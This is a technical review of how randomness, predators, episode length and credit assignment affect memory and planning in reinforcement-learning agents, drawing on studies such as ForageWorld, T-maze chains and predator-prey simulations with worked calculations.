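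| Game | Brute, no repeats | Brute, random repeats | DQN, no repeats | DQN, random repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute records its entire history, far more than DQN receives. Once sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, make histories branch, the same history rarely recurs, so the Brute's records are of little use. DQN's scores barely changed, which suggests that it had been reacting to the screen. Starting each game with a random number of idle steps is a weaker remedy, because everything after the start remains predictable. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training such agents, turns sticky actions on by default. Sticky actions usually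 lowered the scores of the two agents it compared, without changing which agent was better.

Sticky actions also hide a little information, because what happens next depends on the last action the game carried out, which may not be the one the agent chose. An agent can often infer that action from the screen or take precautions. In the game Q*bert, for example, a repeated move can carry the character off the edge of a pyramid, and an agent can reduce the risk by choosing to do nothing just before landing.

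### How information goes out of date

Random changes that the agent can't see make its old observations less reliable. Suppose a hidden switch has two positions and flips with probability p at each step. Let c_k be the probability that the switch is now in the position the agent saw k steps ago. One step later, it is in that position if it was there and didn't flip, or if it was in the other position and did:

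$$c_{k+1} = (1-p)\,c_k + p\,(1-c_k)$$

Subtracting ½ from both sides shows that the distance from ½ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p at every step. The observation is certain to be right when the agent makes it, so c₀ = 1 and

$$c_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (1-2p)^k\right]$$

With p = 0.05, the observation is still right with probability 0.67 after 10 steps and 0.56 after 20. With p = 0.5, it is no better than a coin toss after one step. Zhao and colleagues use this case to show that memory may offer little in highly random environments, whatever network the agent uses. Memory can still help when changes are frequent, though. If p is 0.95, the switch flips at nearly every step, and an agent that remembers an observation and counts the steps since then can predict the position exactly as well as with p = 0.05.

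An agent that sees the switch accurately at every step has no use for old observations, but if its readings are unreliable, it may do better to combine several. Suppose each reading is wrong with probability q = 0.2, like the faulty cue in the T-maze. If the switch never flips, an agent that follows the majority of its last three readings is again right 90 per cent of the time. If the switch flips with probability p = 0.05 at each step, this falls to 86 per cent. At p = 0.16 it is 78 per cent, which is worse than the 80 per cent the agent would get by forgetting the older readings and using only the newest.

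An ideal agent would weight its readings by age, but beyond a certain rate of change even this doesn't help. Suppose a long run of readings has shown "up" and the newest shows "down". Each reading multiplies the odds of the position it shows by L = (1 − q)/q, which is 4 here. Memory changes the agent's guess only if the odds it carried over in favour of "up" are greater than L. In the borderline case, those odds are L before each "up" reading and L² after it, and the possibility of a flip brings them back down to L:

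$$\frac{L^2(1-p) + p}{L^2 p + 1 - p} = L \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = q(1-q)$$

With q = 0.2, the limit is 0.16. If the switch flips with a probability between 0.16 and 0.84, the newest reading gives the best guess, whatever came before. Less reliable readings raise the limit, so memory can improve the guess at more flip probabilities, but it can't when flips are too unpredictable. Even then, past readings can be useful if the agent needs to know how likely its guess is to be right.

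*Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* numerically analyzes the same kind of switch for agents that keep a fading average of their observations. Slow fading works best when readings are often wrong and the switch rarely flips, and fast fading works best when it flips often.

Lee, Flack and Krakauer (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction*, calculate how long an organism's memory should last in a model where the environment favours one of two options and reverses at random. A longer memory averages out more sensing errors, but after a reversal the organism acts on outdated information for longer. If reversals come every τ steps on average, this trade-off makes the best memory length grow roughly with the square root of τ, so when reversals are a quarter as frequent, the best memory is only about twice as long.

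People make a similar trade-off. In *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, participants judged the direction of moving dots that sometimes reversed. When the motion was hard to see and had just reversed, they were right 7 per cent of the time in sessions with rare reversals and 40 per cent in sessions with frequent ones. Longer after a reversal, they were more accurate in the sessions with rare reversals, at 84 per cent compared with 70 per cent. Rats also adjust how quickly they discount old evidence, according to *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment*.

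### Replacing an old memory

When an environment changes, an agent has to replace old information as well as store it. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a chain of T-mazes. Each corridor begins with a new cue that makes the previous one obsolete. The corridors are either all the same length or of random length up to a maximum. The table gives success rates for a length, or maximum length, of ten:

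| Network | One corridor, random length | Three corridors, random lengths | Three corridors, fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Fast and Forgetful Memory | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Stable Hadamard Memory | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Memoryless | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Two newer designs, Fast and Forgetful Memory and Stable Hadamard Memory, could hold one cue for a random length of time and could handle new cues at regular intervals, but they failed when new cues came at random intervals. At regular intervals, the relevant cue is always the same age when the agent reaches the junction, whereas random intervals require the agent to use the latest cue whatever its age.

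Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's success to its forget gates, which multiply each stored number by a factor between 0 and 1. The network learns to set this factor based on what it observes, so a new cue can clear the old one. In Fast and Forgetful Memory, old information fades by a more rigid rule. A recurrent network without gates also did worse than the LSTM, which supports this explanation.

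An agent that tossed a coin at each of three junctions would get all of them right one time in eight, so a score of 0.00 suggests that training failed in some way besides poor overwriting. In a harder task, agents had to keep track of coloured cubes that jumped to new places at random. Every network scored zero, so we can learn little from this task about any particular kind of memory.

### Maps of a changing world

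Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, measured how much change a more elaborate memory can tolerate. Every day, their agent walks from home to food across a 15 × 15 grid in which 30 per cent of cells are barriers. It observes only the adjacent cells. About a tenth of the barriers move overnight, and 2 per cent of the agent's moves go astray. The agent estimates its position by adding up its moves, so a stray move makes this estimate wrong, as in the gusty corridor with a hidden position.

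An agent that built a map from its memories and planned routes on it took 80 steps a day on average. When it had no usable plan, it explored the cells it had visited least that day. An agent that could smell which moves led closer to the food but had almost no memory took 200 steps. Much of this difference did not require a map, since an agent that combined smell with a record of the cells it had visited that day took only 99 steps. An agent with perfect knowledge of the grid would have averaged 15.5.

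On larger grids with no stray moves, the planning agent was more than 30 times as efficient as the agent that relied on smell. Its advantage shrank as stray moves became more common, and eventually the smell-based agent did better. A map is useful only if the agent knows where it is, and position errors also make it record barriers in the wrong places. When Madani and colleagues stopped the map updates after ten days, the planning agent's performance got worse as the barriers continued to move.

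Changes that follow a pattern are a different matter, because an agent with a long enough memory can anticipate them. In another experiment, Madani and colleagues moved the food between two or four corners of the grid, either in a fixed order or at random. The planning agent's average number of steps depended on how many days of memory it kept:

| Memory kept | Two corners, in turn | Two corners, random | Four corners, in turn | Four corners, random |
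|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 178 | 124 | 182 | 179 |
| 2 days | 28 | 81 | 192 | 165 |
| 5 days | 35 | 59 | 33 | 159 |
| 10 days | 30 | 55 | 41 | 129 |

When the food alternated between two corners, two days of memory were enough, because the food was always where it had been two days earlier. When it rotated through four corners, two days did not help, but five were enough. When the food moved at random, a longer memory still helped by retaining all the possible corners, but it could not be used to predict the next one.

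These results show when memory and planning would help, but not whether training would produce them. Madani and colleagues hand-designed the exploration strategies, the rule for switching between them, the method of estimating position and the planning algorithm. The agent learned only what was on its map and how far to trust memories of different ages. They also did not account for the computation required. They tested a DQN agent that learned its behaviour from reward. On a grid without barriers, stray moves or changes, it averaged 20 steps per day over 200 days. With barriers in a tenth of the cells, training became unstable, and some days took tens of thousands of steps. This agent had no memory beyond its weights, so the comparison does not show whether a recurrent network would learn to build a map.

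### Random events during training

Lakhman and Burtsev (2012), in *Neuroevolution Results in Emergence of Short-Term Memory for Goal-Directed Behavior*, let memory develop by itself through simulated evolution. Their world consisted mainly of eight bits. The agent could see all of them and flip one per step. Goals were particular sequences of flips, and longer sequences earned more reward. Once an agent reached a goal, the reward for it dropped to zero and took 30 steps to recover. The agent did not observe its rewards, so it could not see which goals were worth pursuing again.

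Recurrent networks controlled the agents. In each of 5,000 generations, 250 agents lived for 250 steps, and those that collected more reward had more offspring. Mutations changed the strength of connections, added or removed connections, and duplicated neurons. In the noisy version of the world, each bit also flipped by itself with probability 0.0085 per step, or about 17 random flips across all bits in a lifetime.

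Some evolved agents took different actions given the same eight bits, depending on what they had done before. One alternated between two cycles of actions, so the rewards in each could recover while it performed the other. Lakhman and Burtsev compared the histories that led to different actions and found that one agent's memory reached back at least four states. In another mechanism, a neuron's activity slowly faded until the agent switched behaviour, a process that could span up to about 30 states.

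Agents that evolved with mild noise collected more reward than agents that evolved without it, and they usually had a wider range of behaviour. Lakhman and Burtsev report that evolution became much less effective when random changes were more frequent, but they do not show the data. They also did not compare the depth or frequency of memory between noisy and noiseless worlds, so their results show that memory can evolve in a world with some noise, but not that noise caused it. The slow recovery of rewards made memory useful with or without noise.

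Lakhman and Burtsev suggest that unexpected changes favoured agents that could reach goals from many starting points. Random flips might also have knocked agents out of unrewarding cycles, which would have raised their scores without making them more capable. Testing both groups in the same noiseless world would help distinguish these explanations.

In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) ran a test of this kind on reinforcement-learning agents. The agents learned in one long run, without the resets that normally return an agent to a starting position. In a static world, they often got stuck in corners or in areas with nothing to collect. In a more random version, deer wandered or vegetables appeared in new places, so even an agent that did nothing useful met new situations. The researchers then tested all the agents in the static version.

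After training in a static world, agents solved none of the salad-making test tasks if they had trained without resets, and 12 per cent if they had trained with them. Random changes during training raised these rates to 70 and 95 per cent respectively. The test world was static, so random events could not have completed the tasks for the agents. Too much randomness was harmful, and agents did worse with a probability of change of 0.5 than with 0.1. All of these agents used feedforward networks, which carry no internal state from one step to the next, so the random events helped them learn without giving them any memory.

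## Predators and other threats

A predator's next move depends partly on what the agent does, whereas gusts and random flips happen regardless. A predator can also disappear behind an obstacle, and an agent it catches usually can't recover. These features tend to occur together, but they affect memory and planning differently.

### What makes a threat worth remembering

An agent that sees the whole world state doesn't need memory to escape a predator, however dangerous the predator is, and a predator that sees the whole state doesn't need memory to hunt. *R2PS* (2025) starts from an algorithm that calculates the pursuers' moves from everyone's current positions, and these moves are provably optimal when both sides can see everything. When the pursuers' view is limited, keeping a belief about the evader's position makes the pursuit more effective, especially if the evader could be in many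 places.

A larger loss can make such a memory more or less valuable. Suppose an agent sees a predator go behind one of two rocks, and later has to choose between a path past the left rock and a path past the right. The safe path leads to food worth 1, and the other leads to capture, a loss of K. The agent can also stay at home and get 0. Without memory it can only guess between the paths, for an average of (1 − K)/2, so it stays at home if K is greater than 1. If it remembers the sighting, and the predator is still behind the same rock with probability c, the path past the other rock is worth c − (1 − c)K on average. The table shows how much memory adds to the agent's return.

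| Cost of capture, K | Gain from memory, c = 1 | Gain from memory, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 0 |

A severe threat can make memory useless if the agent has a safe retreat, but makes it valuable if the agent has to take a risk. When the agents can stay at home, raising the penalty K at first makes guessing worse and memory more valuable. Once K passes 1, the memoryless agent stays at home, and further increases don't affect it. If the other agent's memory is unreliable, a high enough K keeps that agent at home too, and its memory is then useless. If neither agent can stay at home, the gain from memory is (c − ½)(1 + K), which grows without limit as K rises.

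Danger that the agent can't avoid also reduces the value of information that won't be useful until later. If the agent has a 0.01 probability of being killed at every step, whatever it does, it survives the next 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time, so information that will be useful 100 steps from now is worth correspondingly less.

A pursuer that responds to the agent makes any fixed sequence of moves unreliable, so the agent needs a good reply to each position. It can find one by planning, but training can also store such replies in the network's weights. If the pursuer anticipates the agent's moves, being unpredictable may help, which requires randomness but not memory. *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) links unpredictable movement to evading predators in desert rodents.

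Memory becomes useful again if the pursuer or evader has hidden habits. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, trained a simulated drone to catch another drone within ten seconds, using its camera. In one arena, a wall with a gap could hide the evader even when the camera pointed at it. The evader also followed one of four rules in each episode, such as hovering or flying in a circle, and the pursuer wasn't told which. Earlier images could help the pursuer infer both the evader's position and its rule. However, all the pursuers had recurrent networks, so the experiment does not measure how much memory helped. The study also leaves out opponents with their own memory, which would be another hidden part of the world state.

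A pursuer can be slow to learn the memory it needs. In *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* (2023), a pursuer learned ten times faster when its training also used the evader's future path than when it had to infer the evader's intentions from past positions alone.

### When a reflex is better

A reflex is a fast reactive policy. It is the better choice when an animal has little warning and the same response works against most attacks. According to *Catch me if you can*, laboratory mice flee when a dark disc grows rapidly overhead, like a diving hawk, even if they have never met a bird of prey. Mice evolved this response, so they don't need to remember an attack or compare escape routes.

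Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, argue that life in water favours fast escape reflexes. Animals can see only a short way in water and often have about a second to react. Many fish have a specialised neuron, the Mauthner cell, that speeds up their escape. This circuit disappears from the vertebrate line after amphibians. On land, animals can see about 100 times further, which gives them time to consider where to go.

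Planning takes time because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps planned. With four possible moves per step, there are 4,096 sequences of six moves and about 268 million sequences of fourteen. *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (2022) limits a planner to the time that a mouse's speed would allow. Most simulations used for reinforcement learning pause until the agent chooses, so training in them does not favor quick reflexes over slow calculation.

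### Planning in open and cluttered places

Mugan and MacIver tested when planning helps prey survive. Their simulated prey had to cross a 15 × 15 grid to safety. The predator moved 1.5 times as fast as the prey on average, and it chased the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random.

One kind of prey planned before every move by searching a tree of possible futures, with up to 5,000 simulated states. This let it look about six moves ahead, but the shortest route to safety took fourteen. The other kind acted from habit. It picked a route on which a planning prey had survived, favouring the routes that had worked best, and followed it to the end, even if the predator appeared in front of it.

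Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's view in an open grid to one to five cells. Prey that saw farther survived more often and gained more from extra search. But prey that acted from habit did about as well as the best planners at every visual range, because the successful routes were nearly all alike and kept to the edges.

In a second experiment, the prey could see any distance unless an obstacle was in the way. The researchers measured clutter by its entropy, which depends on the fraction f of cells that are blocked:

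$$H = -f \log_2 f - (1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

Planning outperformed habit only when clutter was moderate, with an entropy between 0.4 and 0.6, which by this formula means obstacles in about 8 to 15 per cent of cells. With fewer obstacles the prey had nowhere to hide, and with more it had few routes to choose from. In between, it had several routes, and the best one depended on what the predator did. Prey that planned hid behind obstacles and lured the predator away.

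Seeing far mattered here too. In the grids with the most varied escape routes, planners that could see at most five cells did no better than prey that acted on habit with unlimited sight. The planners had to average over many places where the predator might be, and they often made fatal mistakes. So when a predator stays out of sight for long, the prey depends more on memory, but its plans become less useful.

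A hybrid prey followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when it entered well-connected ones. It survived about as often as one that always planned.

These experiments measure the benefit of planning but do not test whether training would produce it. Mugan and MacIver gave the planning prey a search algorithm, a complete map, an accurate model of the predator and a way to update its belief about the predator's location. The comparison with habit also exaggerates what planning adds, because the habit prey could not react to the predator, whereas a trained reactive policy could turn away from a predator in view. Increasing the amount of search also helped most at middling clutter, which is better evidence than the comparison with habit.

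### Training predators and prey together

Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi (2022), in *The Introspective Agent*, tested a similar idea with agents that learned from reward. They trained a predator and its prey together, both with recurrent networks, in a round arena with three obstacles. They varied the predator's speed, its field of view and its discount factor, which they call its planning ability. The table gives the number of catches in 10,000 steps by a predator 1.2 times as fast as its prey.

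| Predator's vision | Discount factor 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| Medium | 50 | 60 | 74 |
| Long | 66 | 118 | 132 |

A high discount factor, which gives later rewards more weight, doubled the catches of a predator that could see far but made no difference to one with short vision. It helped little or not at all when the predator was much faster or slower. Pratt and colleagues suggest that a very fast predator can rely on speed, while a very slow one can't catch its prey however well it plans. In another test, predators trained with long vision still benefited from a high discount factor after their vision was shortened.

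The pattern resembles Mugan and MacIver's result for vision, but a higher discount factor only makes training give more weight to later rewards. The resulting network might plan, or it might have learned better reactions. The experiment doesn't show that reward alone produces memory either, because both agents also trained to predict their opponent's location, including when they couldn't see it. Pratt and colleagues found this extra training signal crucial.

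### A larger penalty for being caught

Mice often stop and look around when a predator might be nearby. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared mice with trained agents in the same task. Eight mice crossed an arena full of obstacles to get water while a robot hunted them and blew air at any mouse it caught. In a simulated copy of the arena, agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being caught. The agents could detect the robot only when it was in view.

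The mice reached the goal without being caught in 86 per cent of runs and the agents in about 80 per cent, but they behaved very differently. Mice waited near the start in 27.7 per cent of runs, while the agents never did so in 1,000 runs and took about half as many steps to finish.

Han and colleagues then made the penalty 200 times larger during training. The agents tried more routes and kept closer to the walls, but still didn't wait. They waited in 32.4 per cent of runs when the researchers also penalised situations in which the agents' estimated returns varied widely between actions, as happened when the predator was close.

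Han and colleagues suggest that ordinary agents lack the mice's caution because they have no notion of death. Mice evolved in a world where capture was final, whereas a captured agent starts another episode. But the agents' design could also explain some of the difference. They planned ahead with a learned model of the environment, starting from an encoding of their current observation, and the paper describes no recurrent memory. An agent that forgets the predator as soon as it disappears has less reason to stop and look for it. A large penalty was not enough to make these agents wait, but the experiment didn't test whether the penalty would lead a recurrent agent to remember more.

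### The simulated octopus

Six of seven octopuses relied on simple rules in an experiment on remembering when different foods would be available, although cuttlefish had remembered what was where and when. In *Simulating Episodic Like Memory in Octopus*, Krichmar (2026) asks whether a predator would make memory more worthwhile.

The simulated octopus has a table with an entry for every combination of object, hour of the day and place. After each reward r, the relevant entry moves a tenth of the way towards it:

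$$v \leftarrow v + 0.1\,(r - v)$$

A shrimp is worth 4, so finding one moves a table entry from 0 to 0.4. Krichmar compared this model with four fixed rules, such as always choosing crab or alternating between crab and shrimp. Without a predator, every strategy earned a positive total, and this model earned the most. In a second environment, a predator was present for three of the six hours in each day, and being captured subtracted 8 from the total. Only this model still earned a positive total there.

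The programmer supplied the table, the learning rule and all four simple strategies. The simulation learned only the values in the table, so it can't show that a threat causes memory to develop. The comparison also favours the table, because its options included hiding from the predator, while the four strategies as published were limited to crab and shrimp. Always choosing crab ended near zero, mainly because the crabs happened to be far from the predator. The two environments also differ in size and feeding times.

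The table also differs from memory in the T-maze because it builds up average values over 200 days in which the schedule never changes. A reactive policy with a clock as an input might do just as well by hiding in the dangerous hours and hunting in the others, with the schedule stored in its weights.

### ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that learned to cope with predators while meeting other needs. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96 × 96 grid with a new layout in every episode. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 cells around it, about 1 per cent of the arena, together with its own health, food, water and energy. Cows provide food, but they appear in scattered patches, move around and take time to return after the agent eats them. Lakes provide unlimited water. Predators sometimes appear near food and chase the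 agent if they have a clear view of it. Sleep restores energy, but the agent cannot move while sleeping.

At each step, the reward depends on whether each of the four levels is above 5, about half its maximum:

$$r = 0.1\,\Big(1 + \sum_{\text{four levels}} \mathrm{sign}(\text{level} - 5)\Big)$$

An agent with all four levels above 5 earns 0.5 per step, and each level below 5 reduces this by 0.2. Dying carries no separate penalty, but it ends the episode, so the agent earns no further reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady 0.5 per step has a discounted total of 50, so a healthy agent that dies loses the equivalent of 100 good steps. Episodes could last 100,000 steps, but agents nearly always died sooner.

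The main agent had a recurrent network with 512 numbers in its internal state and trained for three billion steps. It was also trained to predict its position relative to where it started. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a memoryless one, the agent did much worse, getting stuck in small loops and dying earlier. A recurrent network with only 64 numbers in its state also did badly, so an agent needed both memory and a large enough network.

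The agents' routes are further evidence of memory. In a new arena, an agent first made widening loops around its starting point, much as searching ants and bees do. Later it travelled directly between patches it had already found, including some it had not seen for hundreds of steps (Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2025, *ForageWorld*). The layout was new each time, so the network's weights could not have stored the locations.

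### Avoiding places where predators were

To find out what made an agent return to a patch, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices by five agents. A positive coefficient means that a higher value of that variable made the agent more likely to choose the patch.

| History of the patch | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.60 |
| Number of cows seen there | 0.53 |
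| Error in the agent's position estimate there | 0.09 |
| Rate of predator encounters | −0.09 |
| Rate of eating there | −0.08 |
| Rate of drinking there | 0.01 |

All of these except drinking were statistically significant. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows, and they tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. The effect of predators was about a sixth the size of the first two on the model's scale.

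The agents may have remembered where the predators had been, or they may have chosen other patches simply because those were closer after they fled. The published model has no term for distance, so it can't be used to separate these explanations. A more direct test would be to replace an agent's internal state with one from an otherwise similar run without the predator and see whether the agent then returned to the patch.

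### Decoded futures and planning

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the agent's position from its internal state. The probes could recover its position 50 to 100 steps in the past and future with better than chance accuracy. The researchers treat the prediction of future positions as evidence of planning.

This position code depended on the extra training objective. Without it, the probes did no better than chance for either past or future positions, so reward alone didn't produce a position code that a linear probe could read. Performance also dropped in large arenas, but not in small ones. The objective trained agents to predict only their current position, so it didn't directly train them to encode past or future ones.

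A probe can predict an agent's future positions even if the agent doesn't plan. An agent with regular habits will tend to go to certain places from its current position, so a probe can learn these habits from past routes and use the current position to predict the next part of the route. The chance level in these tests was based on the average distance the agent moved, which doesn't rule out this explanation. A stricter test would predict future positions from the agent's actual position, recent movements and needs, then check whether adding its internal state improved the predictions.

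Evidence of planning would have to show that the agent compares possible actions. For example, its internal state might represent two routes before it chooses one, and changing that representation might change the route. Researchers have applied this kind of test to puzzle-solving agents. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, a later account of the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) still describe the decoded positions as a strong sign of planning. But they accept that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish a planned route from one chosen step by step from memory, or by a simple rule. They found that success in ForageWorld required memory, while planning was useful but not necessary.

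### A sudden change during training

Early in training, the agents mostly stayed near their starting point and waited for food to come to them. After about 20,000 rounds of training, or 1.3 billion steps, they abruptly began to travel further, balance food and water better, and make many more tools. Their defence against predators improved more gradually.

This sudden change could have occurred because several abilities became useful together, since long journeys help only if the agent can find its way to food and survive the trip. A more mundane possible explanation is pruning, which removes most of the network's connections and, in the standard settings, also happens at step 20,000. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that pruning had little effect on overall performance, but observing an unpruned agent over the same period would show whether pruning contributed to the change.

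### Taking the predators away

Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested one change to the predators, which left them dangerous but stopped the agents from harming them. The agents moved in similar ways and survived about as long, so they had been relying mainly on escape rather than combat. The settings include a switch for predators, but the researchers report no run with predators turned off.

ForageWorld therefore doesn't show that threat causes memory. With 99 per cent of the arena out of view and food that runs out, an agent would benefit from remembering food patches even without predators. Predators might make memory more useful by giving the agent more to remember, or less useful by killing it before it could use what it remembered. Researchers could test this by training recurrent and memoryless agents with and without predators, keeping the food and arenas the same. If threat makes memory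 more useful, the recurrent agents' advantage should be larger with predators. Researchers could then test whether the agents remembered the threat itself by probing for past predator locations and swapping internal states.

Other studies have changed or removed the predators without measuring memory. *Learning Complex Spatial Behaviours in ABM* (2022) describes prey that trained without a predator and then met one. They kept circling and collecting food, and the circling also helped them avoid danger. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, let predators and prey evolve together and found that better hunters led prey to evolve a stronger fear of them. Fear in that simulation was a negative reward for seeing a predator, so the threat changed what the prey learned to avoid, and they could avoid it without remembering anything from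 one step to the next.

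## Episode length, discounting and credit for early actions

Episodes in ForageWorld could last 100,000 steps, but with a discount factor of 0.99 a reward 500 steps away counts for only about 0.7 per cent of its full value. The agents nevertheless returned to food patches they had not seen for hundreds of steps. Whether this makes ForageWorld a long-horizon task depends on the meaning of "horizon", a word that researchers use for four different quantities:

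| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Episode length | How many steps pass before the environment resets |
| Reach of the discount factor | How far ahead rewards still count |
| Memory length | How far back an agent must remember to act well |
| Credit length | How long a good action takes to show its advantage |

An agent with discount factor γ is usually said to have a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … that it gives to future steps. This horizon is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. When γ is 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63 per cent of the total weight, and all later steps share the remaining 37 per cent. Episode length is a separate setting, and in meta-reinforcement learning the relevant length is the agent's lifetime.

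### Memory length and credit length

Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, gave exact definitions of the other two quantities. A policy's memory length is the smallest number of recent observations, with the actions between them, that determines how it acts. For credit, let G_n(h, a) be the expected sum of the next n rewards if an agent with history h takes action a and then follows its policy. The credit length at h is the smallest n at which a best action a* pulls ahead of every action that is not best:

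$$c(h) = \min\{\,n : G_n(h, a^*) > G_n(h, a') \text{ for every } a' \text{ that is not best}\,\}$$

The credit length of a policy is the largest such n among the histories that occur under it. The table shows estimates by Ni and colleagues for several tasks.

| Task | Longest episode | Memory length | Credit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots that observe positions but not speeds | 1,000 | 2 | Short |
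| Walking robots that receive all their reward at the end | 1,000 | 1 | Whole episode |
| Repeating the first item shown, at every step | 831 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest Memory Maze | 4,000 | Long | At most 225 |
| Passive T-maze | 1,500 | Whole episode | 1 |
| Active T-maze | 500 | Whole episode | Whole episode |

A task can have long episodes without requiring long memory, as the walking-robot tasks do. The repeating task has a memory length of only 2 because the agent can copy its own last answer.

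The T-mazes of Bakker and Lambrechts require both long memory and credit assignment over long delays. The agent is rewarded immediately for the correct final turn, but a step in the wrong direction halfway along the corridor affects its rewards only at the end, by delaying the treasure. An agent that fails may have forgotten the cue, or it may never have learned to walk to the junction.

### A cue at the start and a cue to find

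Ni and colleagues built two T-mazes to separate these causes. In the passive version, the only difficulty is remembering the cue. The agent starts at the cue, and an episode lasts T steps, just enough to walk to the junction and turn. The agent receives a penalty of 1/(T − 1) at every corridor step on which it is behind schedule, so a wasted move lowers its reward immediately. The correct turn gives a reward of 1. The best possible return is 1, and an agent that walks to the junction and guesses gets 0.5 on average.

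In the active version, the cue is one step to the left of the start. The agent has to go left, read the cue and then walk right. Neither direction is penalized on the first step, and the benefit of going left appears only at the final turn.

The researchers trained agents with transformers and with LSTMs for up to 10 million steps, using ten random seeds per setting. The transformers' context covered the whole episode. In the passive maze, transformers solved every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. LSTMs began to fail at 250 steps, and their scores fell below 0.5, so they must have forgotten the cue and also lost reward in the corridor. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps. Transformers did better than LSTMs at around 100 steps, and adding layers helped up to about that length, but four layers were no better than two.

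A transformer that could remember a cue for 1,500 steps therefore failed to learn to fetch one 250 steps before it was needed. The agents did reach the junction, so exploration was not the obstacle in the usual sense. But going left brings no benefit until the agent can use the cue, which it seldom sees before it learns to go left.

The reward rule may add to the difficulty. An agent that goes right immediately gets two steps ahead of schedule and can waste a move without penalty. If it goes left first, one wasted move near the start puts it behind for the rest of the corridor, for a total penalty of nearly 1. So while an agent is still moving randomly, going left first tends to earn less, even though it is the better choice. *MATE* (2026) uses versions of both mazes in which the penalty depends on the agent's movement instead of a schedule. In its active maze, the agent can't move towards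 the junction on the first step and has to ignore a false cue shown at the start.

The pixel-based versions of these tasks gave less clear results. In one, the agent saw a colour, collected apples for a while and then had to choose the door of the same colour. At long delays, transformers chose the right door about a third of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing, although they collected many more apples than LSTMs did. The apples supplied most of the reward, so agents had little to gain from remembering the colour.

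### Later tests of memory and credit

The two mazes give a good reason to treat memory and credit assignment as separate abilities, since the same kind of network succeeded at 1,500 steps in one maze and failed at 250 in the other. Cherepanov and colleagues instead treat them as a single ability to connect events across time. *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (2024) notes that a transformer's direct access to the past does not by itself solve long-term credit assignment. It reports that transformers do better when recorded demonstrations include labels linking each decision to the earlier steps it depends on.

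Transformers can also help with credit when they model the environment. In *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024), a network predicts what a sequence of actions will lead to, and the agent improves each action by following gradients back from the predicted result. A transformer that received the actions directly was the only model that worked reliably as the sequences got longer. Other methods struggled beyond 100 steps. The advantage disappeared when the transformer also received world states, because the gradients then had to pass through a long chain of predicted states.

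Which memory design performs best also depends on the task. *RLBenchNet* (2025) found that two transformers and Mamba-2, a newer recurrent design, were the only models to solve its long memory tasks, while LSTMs and GRUs did not. But LSTMs did well and transformers often failed in Shchendrigin and colleagues' chain of T-mazes, which tests whether agents can replace old cues.

### When training cuts gradients short

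A recurrent network has a further difficulty. To learn what to store, it has to connect an error at step t with what it wrote into its internal state much earlier. The effect of the weights θ on the current internal state z_t is a sum over all earlier steps:

$$\frac{dz_t}{d\theta} = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial z_{t-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial z_{j+1}}{\partial z_j}\right) \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial \theta}$$

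The last factor describes what the network wrote at step j, and the product in brackets describes how that information changed between steps j and t. Computing every term requires a record of the whole past, so most training procedures use truncated backpropagation through time, which keeps only the terms from the last k steps.

Suppose k is 48 and the agent needs a cue from 100 steps ago. An error at the junction can train the network to read whatever trace of the cue is left. It can also improve how the network preserves information, because the same weights operate at every step. But it can't assign credit to the step at which the network received the cue, so training can't directly improve how the network stores that cue.

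In *Streaming Recurrent Memory*, Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood (2026) tested the extreme case, following gradients back only one step. Their network does not have to learn what to store, because a fixed rule stores every input under an address made from its content and a clock. Training mainly adjusts how the network looks things up. It succeeded almost every time in a T-maze with delayed rewards. Short gradients therefore did little damage once the storage rule was fixed, which supports the idea that they mainly interfere with learning what to store.

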